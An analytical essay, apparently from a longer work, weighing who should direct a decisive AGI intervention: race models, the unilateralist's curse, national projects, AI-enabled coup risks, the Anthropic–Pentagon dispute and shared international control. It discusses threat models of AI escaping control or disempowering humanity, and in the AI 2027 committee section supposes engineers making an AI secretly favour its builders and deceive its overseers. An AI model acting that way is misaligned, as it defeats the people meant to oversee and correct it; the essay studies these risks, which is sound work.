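Another reader suggested treating the choice as a matter of degree. One person in a basement with unlimited technical ability would need no political support, and a leader with unlimited political ability would need no technical skill. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and a shortage of one increases the need for the other. Critch liked this suggestion and added that, for AGI, technical ability is more useful for acting alone and political ability is more useful for preserving consent. A team that neglects its relations with governments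 will therefore need a more powerful, and so more dangerous, AI.

Critch cares more about consent here than about official status. His post originally called for evidence to support "legitimate" global regulation. A reader objected that the word conflates several complaints, such as that something doesn't work, that it has bad side effects, or that some agency hasn't approved it. Critch agreed and changed the text to refer to a broader base of consenting actors. A government order could therefore fail to meet his standard, and a voluntary agreement among laboratories could partly meet it.

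### Would the others race anyway?

An obvious reply to Critch's warning about racing is that the laboratories are already racing. Commercial interests, national interests and ambition are more than enough to drive the race, so one company's private intentions add little to it. On this view, defenders of pivotal acts didn't create the problem, and most would gladly drop the idea if someone ended the race by other means.

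There is plenty of evidence that people see a decisive lead as a prize worth racing for. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement would be very unstable in the early period around superintelligence, because each side would be too tempted to break out and reach a decisive advantage, and too afraid that the other would. But his argument can also be used against the reply. Aschenbrenner describes a race that people run because they expect the winner to gain lasting power over the loser, and a company that announces a plan to halt all its rivals confirms that expectation.

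In discussing the United States and China, *Counter considerations on AI arms races* separates two claims that supporters of racing tend to conflate. One is that a bid for decisive advantage is worth making even if it provokes a similar bid from the other side. The other, which they make more often, is that the other side would race whatever anyone did. The same distinction applies to a company's plan to act alone. The plan adds little danger if rivals would race regardless, but if they are racing partly because they fear what the company will do, the plan helps cause the race used to justify it.

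One compromise raised in the discussion of Critch's post was that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but a decent team that happened to have an AI capable of one should go ahead. Good people wouldn't need to race one another under this norm, since each would be content for another good person to get there first. But a norm has to be public to guide anybody. Once this one is public, every laboratory knows that a competitor with a sufficient lead may shut it down, and has to judge whether that competitor is good. Laboratories that disagree about how to make AI safe are unlikely to agree about which of them are good.

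### A race between two developers

*Claim*, a short forum post, models the worry mathematically, with two equally capable developers each deciding whether to race. Racing causes a catastrophe, worth −1 to both, with probability p. If there is no catastrophe, the developer that finishes first gets u₁ and the other gets u₂, which is smaller because each would rather be in control. If neither races, both get 0.

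When only one developer races, it receives (1 − p)u₁ − p on average and the other receives (1 − p)u₂ − p. When both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the outcome depends on what the winner can do. If the winner can halt its rival, the world runs the risk only once, and each developer can expect

(1 − p)(u₁ + u₂)/2 − p.

If the winner can't do so, the rival finishes as well and the world runs the risk twice. It survives both with probability (1 − p)², so each developer can expect

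(1 − p)²(u₁ + u₂)/2 − [1 − (1 − p)²].

The table gives one developer's average payoff for two sets of values.

| Values | Can the winner halt its rival? | Both race | It races alone | It holds back alone | Nobody races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3, u₁ = 0.4, u₂ = 0.1 | Yes | −0.125 | −0.02 | −0.23 | 0 |
| p = 0.3, u₁ = 0.4, u₂ = 0.1 | No | −0.3875 | −0.02 | −0.23 | 0 |
| p = 0.1, u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0.5 | Yes | 0.575 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0 |
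| p = 0.1, u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0.5 | No | 0.4175 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0 |

For the more dangerous technology in the top two rows, if the winner can halt its rival, a developer that expects the other to race should race too, since racing yields −0.125 and holding back yields −0.23. The rival has already exposed everyone to a 30% risk, and joining the race doesn't increase that risk but gives the second developer an even chance of winning. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. This remains true however small the gap between u₁ and u₂, so even a slight preference for one's own project is enough to sustain a race, which is a problem for the norm about good people.

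If the winner can't halt its rival, joining the race adds a second 30% risk to the first. Holding back is then better whatever the other developer does, because it yields −0.23 rather than −0.3875 if the other races, and 0 rather than −0.02 if the other holds back. With these values, sensible developers might race only if the winner could carry out a pivotal act.

It doesn't make a race inevitable. A developer that expects its rival to hold back still does better by holding back too, and getting 0, than by racing alone for −0.02. So there are two stable outcomes, both developers racing or both holding back, and which one occurs depends on trust. If a developer thinks its rival will race with probability q, racing has an expected value of −0.125q − 0.02(1 − q) and holding back has one of −0.23q. Racing becomes the better choice once q exceeds 0.16, or about one in six. Rumours from a former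 employee, of the kind that worry Critch, could easily create that much suspicion.

The post is even more pessimistic, and concludes that mutual restraint can never survive small mistakes by the players. That conclusion is too strong, because with these values restraint survives any doubt below 16%. The post also includes a warning that its author left the algebra to software and did not check the results carefully.

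The bottom two rows favour the other side. Here the technology is less dangerous and both prizes are large, so both developers race whether or not the winner can halt its rival. A winner who stops the other project therefore lowers the risk to the world from 1 − 0.9² = 19% to 10%. People who think the race would happen anyway will find these rows more realistic, while people who think companies race because they fear one another will find the top rows more realistic.

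But the model holds p, the risk of a single attempt, fixed, and Critch's main objection to racing is that desperate people take more risks. If the prospect of being halted for good made both developers hurry, and this raised the risk of a single attempt from 10% to 20%, the winner's power to stop the second attempt would no longer make the world safer. The model also assumes that the pivotal act is safe and certain to work. It leaves out third developers, governments, inspections of a rival's laboratory, and differences in skill or caution between the two developers.

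The game also leaves out everyone except the developers. In the bottom rows of the table, the developers are right, given their own interests, to prefer a race to no race, because each expects to gain from it. A person who shared the risk of catastrophe but none of the benefit would be worse off in every race in the table and could make no move in the game.

### Five teams and one mistake

Rivalry aside, there is a problem even if every team able to carry out a pivotal act is honest, unselfish and reasonably good at judging whether to do it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains this problem by comparing it to an auction. Bidders' estimates of an oil field's value may be right on average, but the bidder with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high. Similarly, when several people can each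 take a drastic step on their own, the person with the most favourable view of it is the one who acts.

In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. When the step is harmful, each agent has some probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If there are N agents whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If each team has a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful step, the chance that at least one acts is 10% with one team and about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five.

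In his argument about fifty companies, Bensinger used the same arithmetic to support decisive action. As more projects become able to build AGI, it becomes more likely that one of them will build it unsafely, but also that one will attack the others when it shouldn't, perhaps because it trusts an unsafe AI or wrongly believes a rival is about to launch. Yudkowsky expected five more actors to catch up within two years of the first. If he is right, a mistaken pivotal act is most likely during the same period when a pivotal act seems most urgent.

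The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a decision of this kind in 1939. He had noticed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody, as others may also have done. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by Bostrom and colleagues' account set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether speaking up was a mistake. But the case shows a conscientious person giving up his silence because he feared a race that turned out to be much less close than he had thought.

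Teams can correct for the curse without talking to each other. Each team can judge its evidence on the assumption that every other team has looked at its own and declined to act, since its decision makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true values are spread around zero and the typical error is as large as the spread. A team on its own should act on any estimate above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two teams and to 1 with four.

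They recommend a principle of conformity, which asks agents in this position to make themselves less likely to act alone, for instance by obeying existing laws or holding a vote. If the five teams above acted only when at least three of them agreed, the chance of a wrongful act would fall from 41% to just under 1%. Scientists have held back together before. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled on guidelines. However, hardly anyone was making money from the work at the time.

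Who gets to vote is again a question of legitimacy. If only the teams able to act can vote, millions of people whom the act would affect have no vote. The electorate would also be skewed toward acting, because it would exclude anyone who thought the act was a bad idea and so never built the means to carry it out. For AGI, that would exclude every researcher who thought it too dangerous to build.

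The assumption that errors are independent is a strong one. AI laboratories read the same papers and hire from one another, so if one is wrong about whether its AI is safe, others may well be wrong for the same reason. If all five always erred together, the chance of a wrongful act would be 10% rather than 41%, but voting would not reduce it. The model also assumes that the value of the act doesn't depend on who performs it. That is reasonable for releasing a scientific result but wrong for a pivotal act, which leaves the actor with enormous power, so the case for caution is stronger than the model implies.

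Defenders of acting alone can also cite the curse, because it applies when any one group can block a plan. If a good plan needs the agreement of all five teams and each wrongly refuses 10% of the time, at least one team blocks it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The curse therefore doesn't support requiring everyone's consent.

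One objection is that much progress came from people who ignored their colleagues. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. Neither reply helps much in deciding whether a particular dissenter is right to act alone. But after Ellsberg acted, newspapers could criticise him, a court could try him, and the country could argue about what it had learned. A team that had disarmed every rival could be held to account only if it agreed to be.

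### Many small reductions in risk

Yudkowsky would have been more or less content to give control of the universe to either of two researchers. One of them, Paul Christiano, doesn't think anyone should seek that power. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because the risk can fall a great deal without any particular act being pivotal.

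Christiano thinks aligned AI could reduce the risk in several ways. It could speed up alignment research and convincingly demonstrate what unaligned AI might do. It could also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if well-behaved systems had already repaired the world's insecure servers and taken the easy profits, a rogue AI would find fewer computers to seize and less money to buy others. None of this requires one company to overpower the rest. Christiano also thinks that anyone with the power to impose even one limited policy on the world could dictate everything else, which is a further reason not to seek that power.

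Christiano isn't confident that things will turn out well. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will permanently disempower humanity, that people may get little warning, and that the world may respond in a totally unproductive way. The COVID-19 pandemic lowered his expectations further. He and Yudkowsky disagree largely about which abilities AI will gain first. Yudkowsky expects any AI strong enough to help with this problem to be strong enough to kill everyone. Christiano expects AI to help with alignment research well before it is catastrophically dangerous, and by the time it can double the pace of AI research, he expects it to greatly speed up alignment research too. If he is right, there would be a period in which ordinary work could lower the risk.

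A reader of Critch's post questioned whether other projects had to be stopped. If the first AGI were safe, it could help people to develop vaccines against engineered viruses, deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that attacked, and broker compromises between rivals. With its head start, it might also grow faster than the others by peaceful means. But the reader also noted that caution takes time and money, so a careless project could overtake a careful one that started ahead.

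In the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one commenter compared AI to a nuclear power station, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. The commenter granted that heroic acts can matter. Firefighters might save a plant by supplying emergency cooling, and armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and stopping the reactor properly. But most of the safety comes from other measures. The commenter thought that searching for pivotal acts replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one, and challenged readers to name any such act from the past three billion years.

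The commenter preferred to look for forces that steadily push AI development in a good direction. For instance, developers might come to want better alignment for commercial reasons, because aligned systems perform better or because alignment tools help in designing competitive products. The commenter admitted that this incentive might not be sufficient on its own, but enough such forces could gradually change the course of AI development without any event that looked important at the time.

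Bensinger was not persuaded. He thinks AGI destroys the world by default, and he sees no smooth process leading from 2022 to a good future without major, deliberate actions. He argued that a rule of thumb such as "heroism rarely improves complex systems" may be true in general but doesn't help people recognize exceptions, and that people who relied on it would die. In his view, we can learn little from the fact that nobody has carried out a pivotal act before, because nobody has built AGI before either. He also suspected that vague plans feel more hopeful than concrete ones mainly because they let people avoid thinking through the unpleasant details.

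Invented numbers help show what divides them. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 10%, which adds up to about 65% over ten years. Three modest measures that each cut the risk by 30% would bring it down to 3.4% a year, or about 29% over ten years. Together they would more than halve the ten-year risk, though no single measure would be pivotal. Over fifty years, however, even the lower rate adds up to about 83%, so small improvements that stop there only postpone the catastrophe. Another participant in the discussion had this in mind when insisting that a collection of helpful-sounding plans still has to get humanity out of the acute risk period.

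If the yearly risk starts at 10% and people keep improving enough to halve it every year, the total risk over all time is only about 19%, even though no year contains a decisive act. Many small reductions can therefore add up without any of them being dramatic, provided they keep coming faster than new dangers do. Christiano and the commenter give reasons to think they might, but Bensinger is right that neither shows how those reasons lead to a risk close to zero. His own plan has a corresponding weakness, since a single act leaves no further protection if the team has misjudged its AI.

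### Altman's warning

By August 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had raised a related concern in public, telling the podcaster David Senra he worried that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, leaving everyone else without a say. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he thought fear of AI escaping human control could help bring this about. In his view, some people are so troubled by the danger that they feel a need to protect the world, and become willing to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

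This resembles Critch's account of how a sincere wish to prevent disaster turns into a claim to power. Critch's remedy is for companies to bring in outsiders who can regulate them, whereas TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* presents Altman's remarks as part of a case against government regulation. Altman wants social choices to steer AI, but it is hard to see what would oblige a company to follow those choices if governments don't make them binding.

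Altman is also an interested party. Wheatley took the remarks as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and noted that OpenAI's own most powerful models are closed. The criticism only partly fits Amodei, because he has been calling for governments to have more power over AI companies, including his own. Someone who fears control by a few companies might well see that as a remedy, but if the worry is control by a few people, they might ask which officials would get the power.

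## The case for direction by a national government

One view is that the power should go to the officials who already command the army. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued this in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it insane to suppose that the US government would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. His argument was mainly a forecast, but he also thought the alternatives were worse.

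### What a state has that a company lacks

A decisive sequence probably ends with someone enforcing a rule on people who don't want to obey it. In a democracy, voters can remove the people who order the enforcement, courts can overturn their orders, and the law reserves large-scale use of force for the government. A company has no comparable authority. If the five defensive tasks ended with inspectors entering a data centre, a government could send them with a warrant, but a company's inspectors would be trespassing.

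Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon, and democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the military. He considers it radical to leave such a weapon with private chief executives and hope that they become benevolent dictators. He thinks one of them could plausibly overthrow the US government. By contrast, courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for hundreds of years. He adds that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test, presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

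He also doubts that any company could stop Chinese spies from stealing a superintelligence, whereas a government could vet the researchers, watch them and guard the buildings. Competing companies find it hard to pause for safety, because a rival might use the time to overtake them. A merged project could give up part of its lead to work on safety. Merging would end the race among American companies, which worried Critch, but not the race with China.

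In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how a company could become more powerful than its government. Cotra compares AI to cars, which the police need because criminals have them. For the same reason, every country's military could eventually depend completely on AI. The top AI companies are currently within a few months of one another, which limits what any of them could do alone, but Cotra thinks the leader could gain unprecedented power. If a government waited for this to happen, its own defences might already depend on the models of the company it wanted to restrain.

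### Who would approve the tasks

Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement closer to defence contracting than to outright nationalisation. AI laboratories, cloud computing companies and the government might form a joint venture, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site. Congress would fund the venture and act as a check on it, and he suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

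These arrangements would give legislators a say over the budget and appointments, but not necessarily over individual tasks. Someone in a chain of command leading up to the president would decide those. Aschenbrenner admits that almost no one has worked out what a sane chain of command would look like. Congress could cut off funding, but an annual budget is a slow way to supervise a project whose situation he expects to change every week.

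*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a board approve red lines on how much authority AI systems may have in automated research. Oversight would have to increase as AI sped up the research. A geopolitics division would prepare for emergencies, including theft of the model and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

Red lines are quicker to apply than a vote on every task, but they suit dangers visible in a single task. All five defensive tasks might stay within them. The board's independence would also depend on who could dismiss its members, because a board that the president could dismiss at will would offer little protection against a power grab by the president.

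*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) treats the project's chain of command, ownership and funding as separate subjects. It is right to separate them, because a company could own the data centres and Congress could pay for them while the president alone chose what the AI worked on.

No project of this kind had appeared by the spring of 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts as of 21 May, found that most of the technological ones were holding up. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Some of his deadlines, however, were still a year or two away.

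The government has since endorsed an arrangement that leaves much of the supervision to the companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment assigns audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

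### Few people, in secret

The Manhattan Project is the obvious precedent for a secret national project, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges that it began badly. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research. An American committee ignored for months a British report that a bomb was inevitable. Leo Szilard, who had seen the possibility early, believed that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government AI project would be competent either.

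The Manhattan Project's secrecy is a more serious problem for an argument based on elections and courts. Congress and the vice president did not know about the bomb, and voters could hardly hold anyone to account for a weapon they had never heard of. Aschenbrenner says the country probably shouldn't repeat this, which is why he wants Senate confirmation. But he also wants extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and limits on their freedom to leave. Those measures would make it harder for researchers to pass secrets to China, but also to tell a senator that the AI project was doing something illegal.

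A further difficulty is that his own argument about chief executives also applies to presidents. He thinks a chief executive could seize power without employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president's AI could replace many of the analysts, officials and soldiers whose refusal would otherwise stop an illegal order. Generals have long acted as a check by refusing illegal orders, but that check works only while presidents need generals. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists AI that is loyal to an institution's leaders among the main risk factors for a coup.

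Elections might also come too late. Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems making a decade's worth of progress in AI research within a year. A US president, who serves for four years, could therefore begin and finish a decisive sequence before voters had a chance to object, even if elections were held on time and fair.

Only Americans would vote in the election. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, and on Locke's theory their consent can't bind the other 96%. Aschenbrenner would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on some uses of AI. He also wants the United States to enforce this arrangement if necessary. A government that accepts because it could not resist has not consented in Locke's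 sense.

A defender can reply that governments often endanger foreigners without asking them first, for example by building nuclear weapons. If nobody can obtain the whole world's consent in time, it may be better for the group directing the AI to answer to 4% of humanity than to a company's board. This is a reasonable argument for preferring a government to a company, but it doesn't give the government a right to rule abroad. It also depends on the 4% knowing enough, soon enough, to hold the group to account.

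### Forethought's estimates

In November 2026, Forethought, a research group that has studied AI-enabled coups, published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which tries to quantify these dangers. The pseudonymous author, nonplus, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem.

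Presidents, prime ministers and other national leaders feature in more than half of the 23%. Two large routes contribute the most. In the first, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the second, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%. That figure is lower mainly because a company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

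These numbers are one person's judgment. nonplus gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model, but the model's inputs are also gut estimates, though more detailed ones. Such a model can help keep guesses consistent without making any of them more accurate.

Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both conditions would hold would put the probability of this kind of takeover at 11.5%, plus the probability that a condition fails and the takeover happens anyway. If nobody solves alignment, for example, people might lose control to the AI instead.

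The 8% is low because a separate government stands in the company's way, so these figures don't show that a company is a safer director than a government. A national project that merged the government and the company would remove much of that obstacle and bring the president and the leading company together, as in the second of the large routes. But it might also help the democracies stay ahead of an autocracy, which would make the first route less likely. Which effect is larger depends on how the project limits the president's power and how close the autocracy is to catching up.

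### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought in public over who decides how the military may use an AI model. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

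The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives both sides' reasons. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called these concerns understandable when he met the company on 24 February. But he said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and that they "would never hold any veto power" over it.

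Hegseth has a strong case. Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, but nobody outside Anthropic chooses its executives, and a military can't easily plan around a supplier that may object to a mission. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted part of this, saying publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

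The Pentagon could have accepted that offer, but Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to its terms. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to dangers such as sabotage or spying. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

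Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, then issued formal designations in early March. The designations relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had broken the procurement law it relied on. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after the military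 deployed it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its views.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

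The judges drew opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody fully understands how AI models work. At the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the company, could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, unpredictability is a reason to be careful with every supplier, and only the government's distrust is specific to Anthropic.

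Both rulings stood in November because they concern separate designations under separate laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

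### Who decided what Claude could do

The court record shows that Anthropic had little control over a model once the Pentagon had it. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not directly see what the military did with Claude. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores for users' requests, but the company had no access to the scores, and the tool could not block anything.

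Anthropic still had some influence because it could train Claude to behave in certain ways before delivery, negotiate the contract, and refuse to supply the next version. That influence was weaker because the Pentagon could buy from competitors that made no such demands. If only one company had an AI capable of a decisive sequence, its refusal would be a veto, but the government would also have a much stronger reason to take the model by law or by force. Hegseth had raised the possibility of compulsion even though he said he could replace Anthropic's product.

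A limit of "all lawful uses" has a better claim to authority than a company's terms of service, because the public's representatives make the laws. But the department's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what was lawful, and often the only people who knew the question had come up. The limit is also weak when AI makes something possible before legislators have considered it, as Anthropic feared with surveillance. Congress could settle both disputed uses by statute. Instead, Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, spent three months emailing each other draft contract language, which is a poor way to set national policy whoever prevailed.

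The case also tests the claim that courts can check a government that directs AI. Lin's judgment shows that a company can beat the president in court, but it came six months after Trump's order. In the separate Washington case, the appeals court declined in April to suspend the other designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Directors of a decisive sequence would almost certainly say that they too were acting in an emergency, and they might finish the sequence before a court reached judgment.

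Michael also wrote the memorandum that justified one of the designations. In October a new body called the Super Intelligence Force assigned him to set up a system for reporting AI incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). One official would therefore design the reporting system for an industry that his department buys from, after arguing for blacklisting one of its leading companies. He might do this fairly, but it gives one person a good deal of power over the industry.

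### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a government and a company directing superintelligence together. Rodriguez and Cox summarise its two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. In the ending where people slow down and solve alignment, the AI systems answer to an ad hoc oversight committee. The committee's members are the president, the president's appointees and the company's chief executive, according to TubeGraph's summary of an interview with the authors.

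Suppose the committee has nine members with one vote each: the president, seven appointees and the chief executive. If the appointees follow the president, the chief executive loses every disputed vote eight to one. Four appointees could join the chief executive and outvote the president five to four, but the president could replace them before the next meeting, so they would be independent only as long as the president allowed it.

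The president could not dismiss the head of a private company so easily, but could threaten the company with the measures that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The chief executive's power would come from running the company that built the AI. Its engineers would know how they trained the system and might be able to delay a task or make the AI secretly favour their employer. The chief executive could therefore obstruct the president, and perhaps deceive the whole committee, without any formal right to overrule it.

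The committee's votes would matter only if the AI followed them. If it accepted orders from any member, whoever reached it first could act before the others met. If it put the president's orders above the committee's, the other eight members would only be advisers. Who is in charge would therefore depend more on the engineers who decide whose instructions the AI accepts than on the committee's written rules.

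Nobody on this committee represents Congress, the courts or another country. Congress could pass a law abolishing the committee, but it would need officials and soldiers to enforce that law, and the committee might already command the AI that had replaced many of them. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, said in the interview that more democratic control of AI would be in the interest of everyone except the small group at the top. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the authors were recommending a deal among all the major world powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

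## The case for direction shared among states and institutions

If neither a company nor a president should direct a decisive sequence alone, several governments and institutions could direct it together. Each would have to persuade the others before acting, so one bad leader or one mistaken laboratory could do less damage. People who favour this disagree about what the partners should share. Critch would divide the work of ending the danger, others would have states build one AI together, and MIRI now wants states to agree not to build superintelligence until it is safe.

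### An immune system built in parts

Critch opposes planning for pivotal acts but thinks the world may still need a change of the same size. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he proposes making this change through a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do a part. His example is an "AI immune system". Engineers make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters disables any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Building this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed and built the emitters and several states installed them on their own territory.

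Critch thinks the second route is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier because it avoids the fear and mistrust he expects from a plan to act alone. He admits the example needs a lot more detail, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied under the post by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused to submit its computers for monitoring. If the plan was to kill that country's leaders with AI drones, he asked who would control the drones and whether those people would stay friendly to the public. He had used "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He thought Critch's version sounded gentler only because it was vaguer.

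Another commenter suspected that a non-nuclear pulse weapon still needs an explosive warhead, so a network of emitters might be a network of missiles. The commenter asked how often the network would fire at the wrong computers, and what a network in the United States would do about a suspect AI in China. Nobody yet knows how to detect a rogue AI reliably. One participant argued that any software complex enough to detect one would also be complex enough for a clever AI to hack.

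Yudkowsky is right that dividing up the construction doesn't remove the force. Ten states could each build a tenth of the system and still connect it to a single control room. But force doesn't have to mean a world dictatorship. If each state runs the emitters on its own territory, under its own courts, nobody can shut down another member's data centres without that member's help, whereas a company that owned the whole network could.

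This protection doesn't extend to an eleventh state that refuses to join. To stop a rogue AI there, the ten would have to use force against that state, and its people would take little comfort in knowing that ten governments had agreed to this rather than one. Sharing power limits what the partners can do to one another much more than what they can do to outsiders.

### A rival two years from deployment

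In 2022, the AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield considered the options of a state that has strong evidence (more than 75% confidence) that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and that fears for its own interests or values. The state can accept this, negotiate an agreement before the rival deploys, or threaten to stop the rival's project.

Accepting a rival's lead doesn't risk a war, but it lets the rival decide alone how safe the AI has to be and what it is for. Small countries may have no other option. Great powers rarely choose it, although Britain gave way to the United States as the leading power without fighting, and the Soviet Union accepted its own end without a major war.

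A state doesn't need anyone's agreement to threaten a rival. It could cut off the rival's supply of chips or cloud computing, sabotage its data centres, or eventually bomb them. Belfield's example is Iran's nuclear programme, which other states tried to stop with sanctions and with Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed a significant share of Iran's centrifuges but only delayed the work. Belfield's main worry about threats is that a state whose threat fails is tempted to try something stronger. In June 2025 Israel and the United States did bomb Iranian nuclear sites. The same escalation between two nuclear powers could be catastrophic.

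Belfield therefore thinks an agreement may be the least bad response. One main clause would forbid deployment until the developer could prove that the AI was aligned, and the other would settle which uses and goals the AI could serve. Belfield calls the negotiation over these uses and goals a "short reflection" because states would have to do some of the work of Ord's long reflection before anybody deployed the AI.

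Using AI for medical research or clean energy would cause little argument, and almost everyone would reject an AI that promoted one state's ideology. Many other uses are harder to classify. Physics research could produce a new source of energy or a new weapon. Even work to prevent human extinction could alarm governments if it involved surveillance or interfered with their armed forces.

The clause on uses addresses a problem that bounded tasks do not solve, which is what the directors do with an AI that works exactly as they intend. The clause would be difficult to write because a list of permitted uses, like a set of red lines, could allow all five defensive tasks. The parties would therefore also have to approve the plan behind those tasks.

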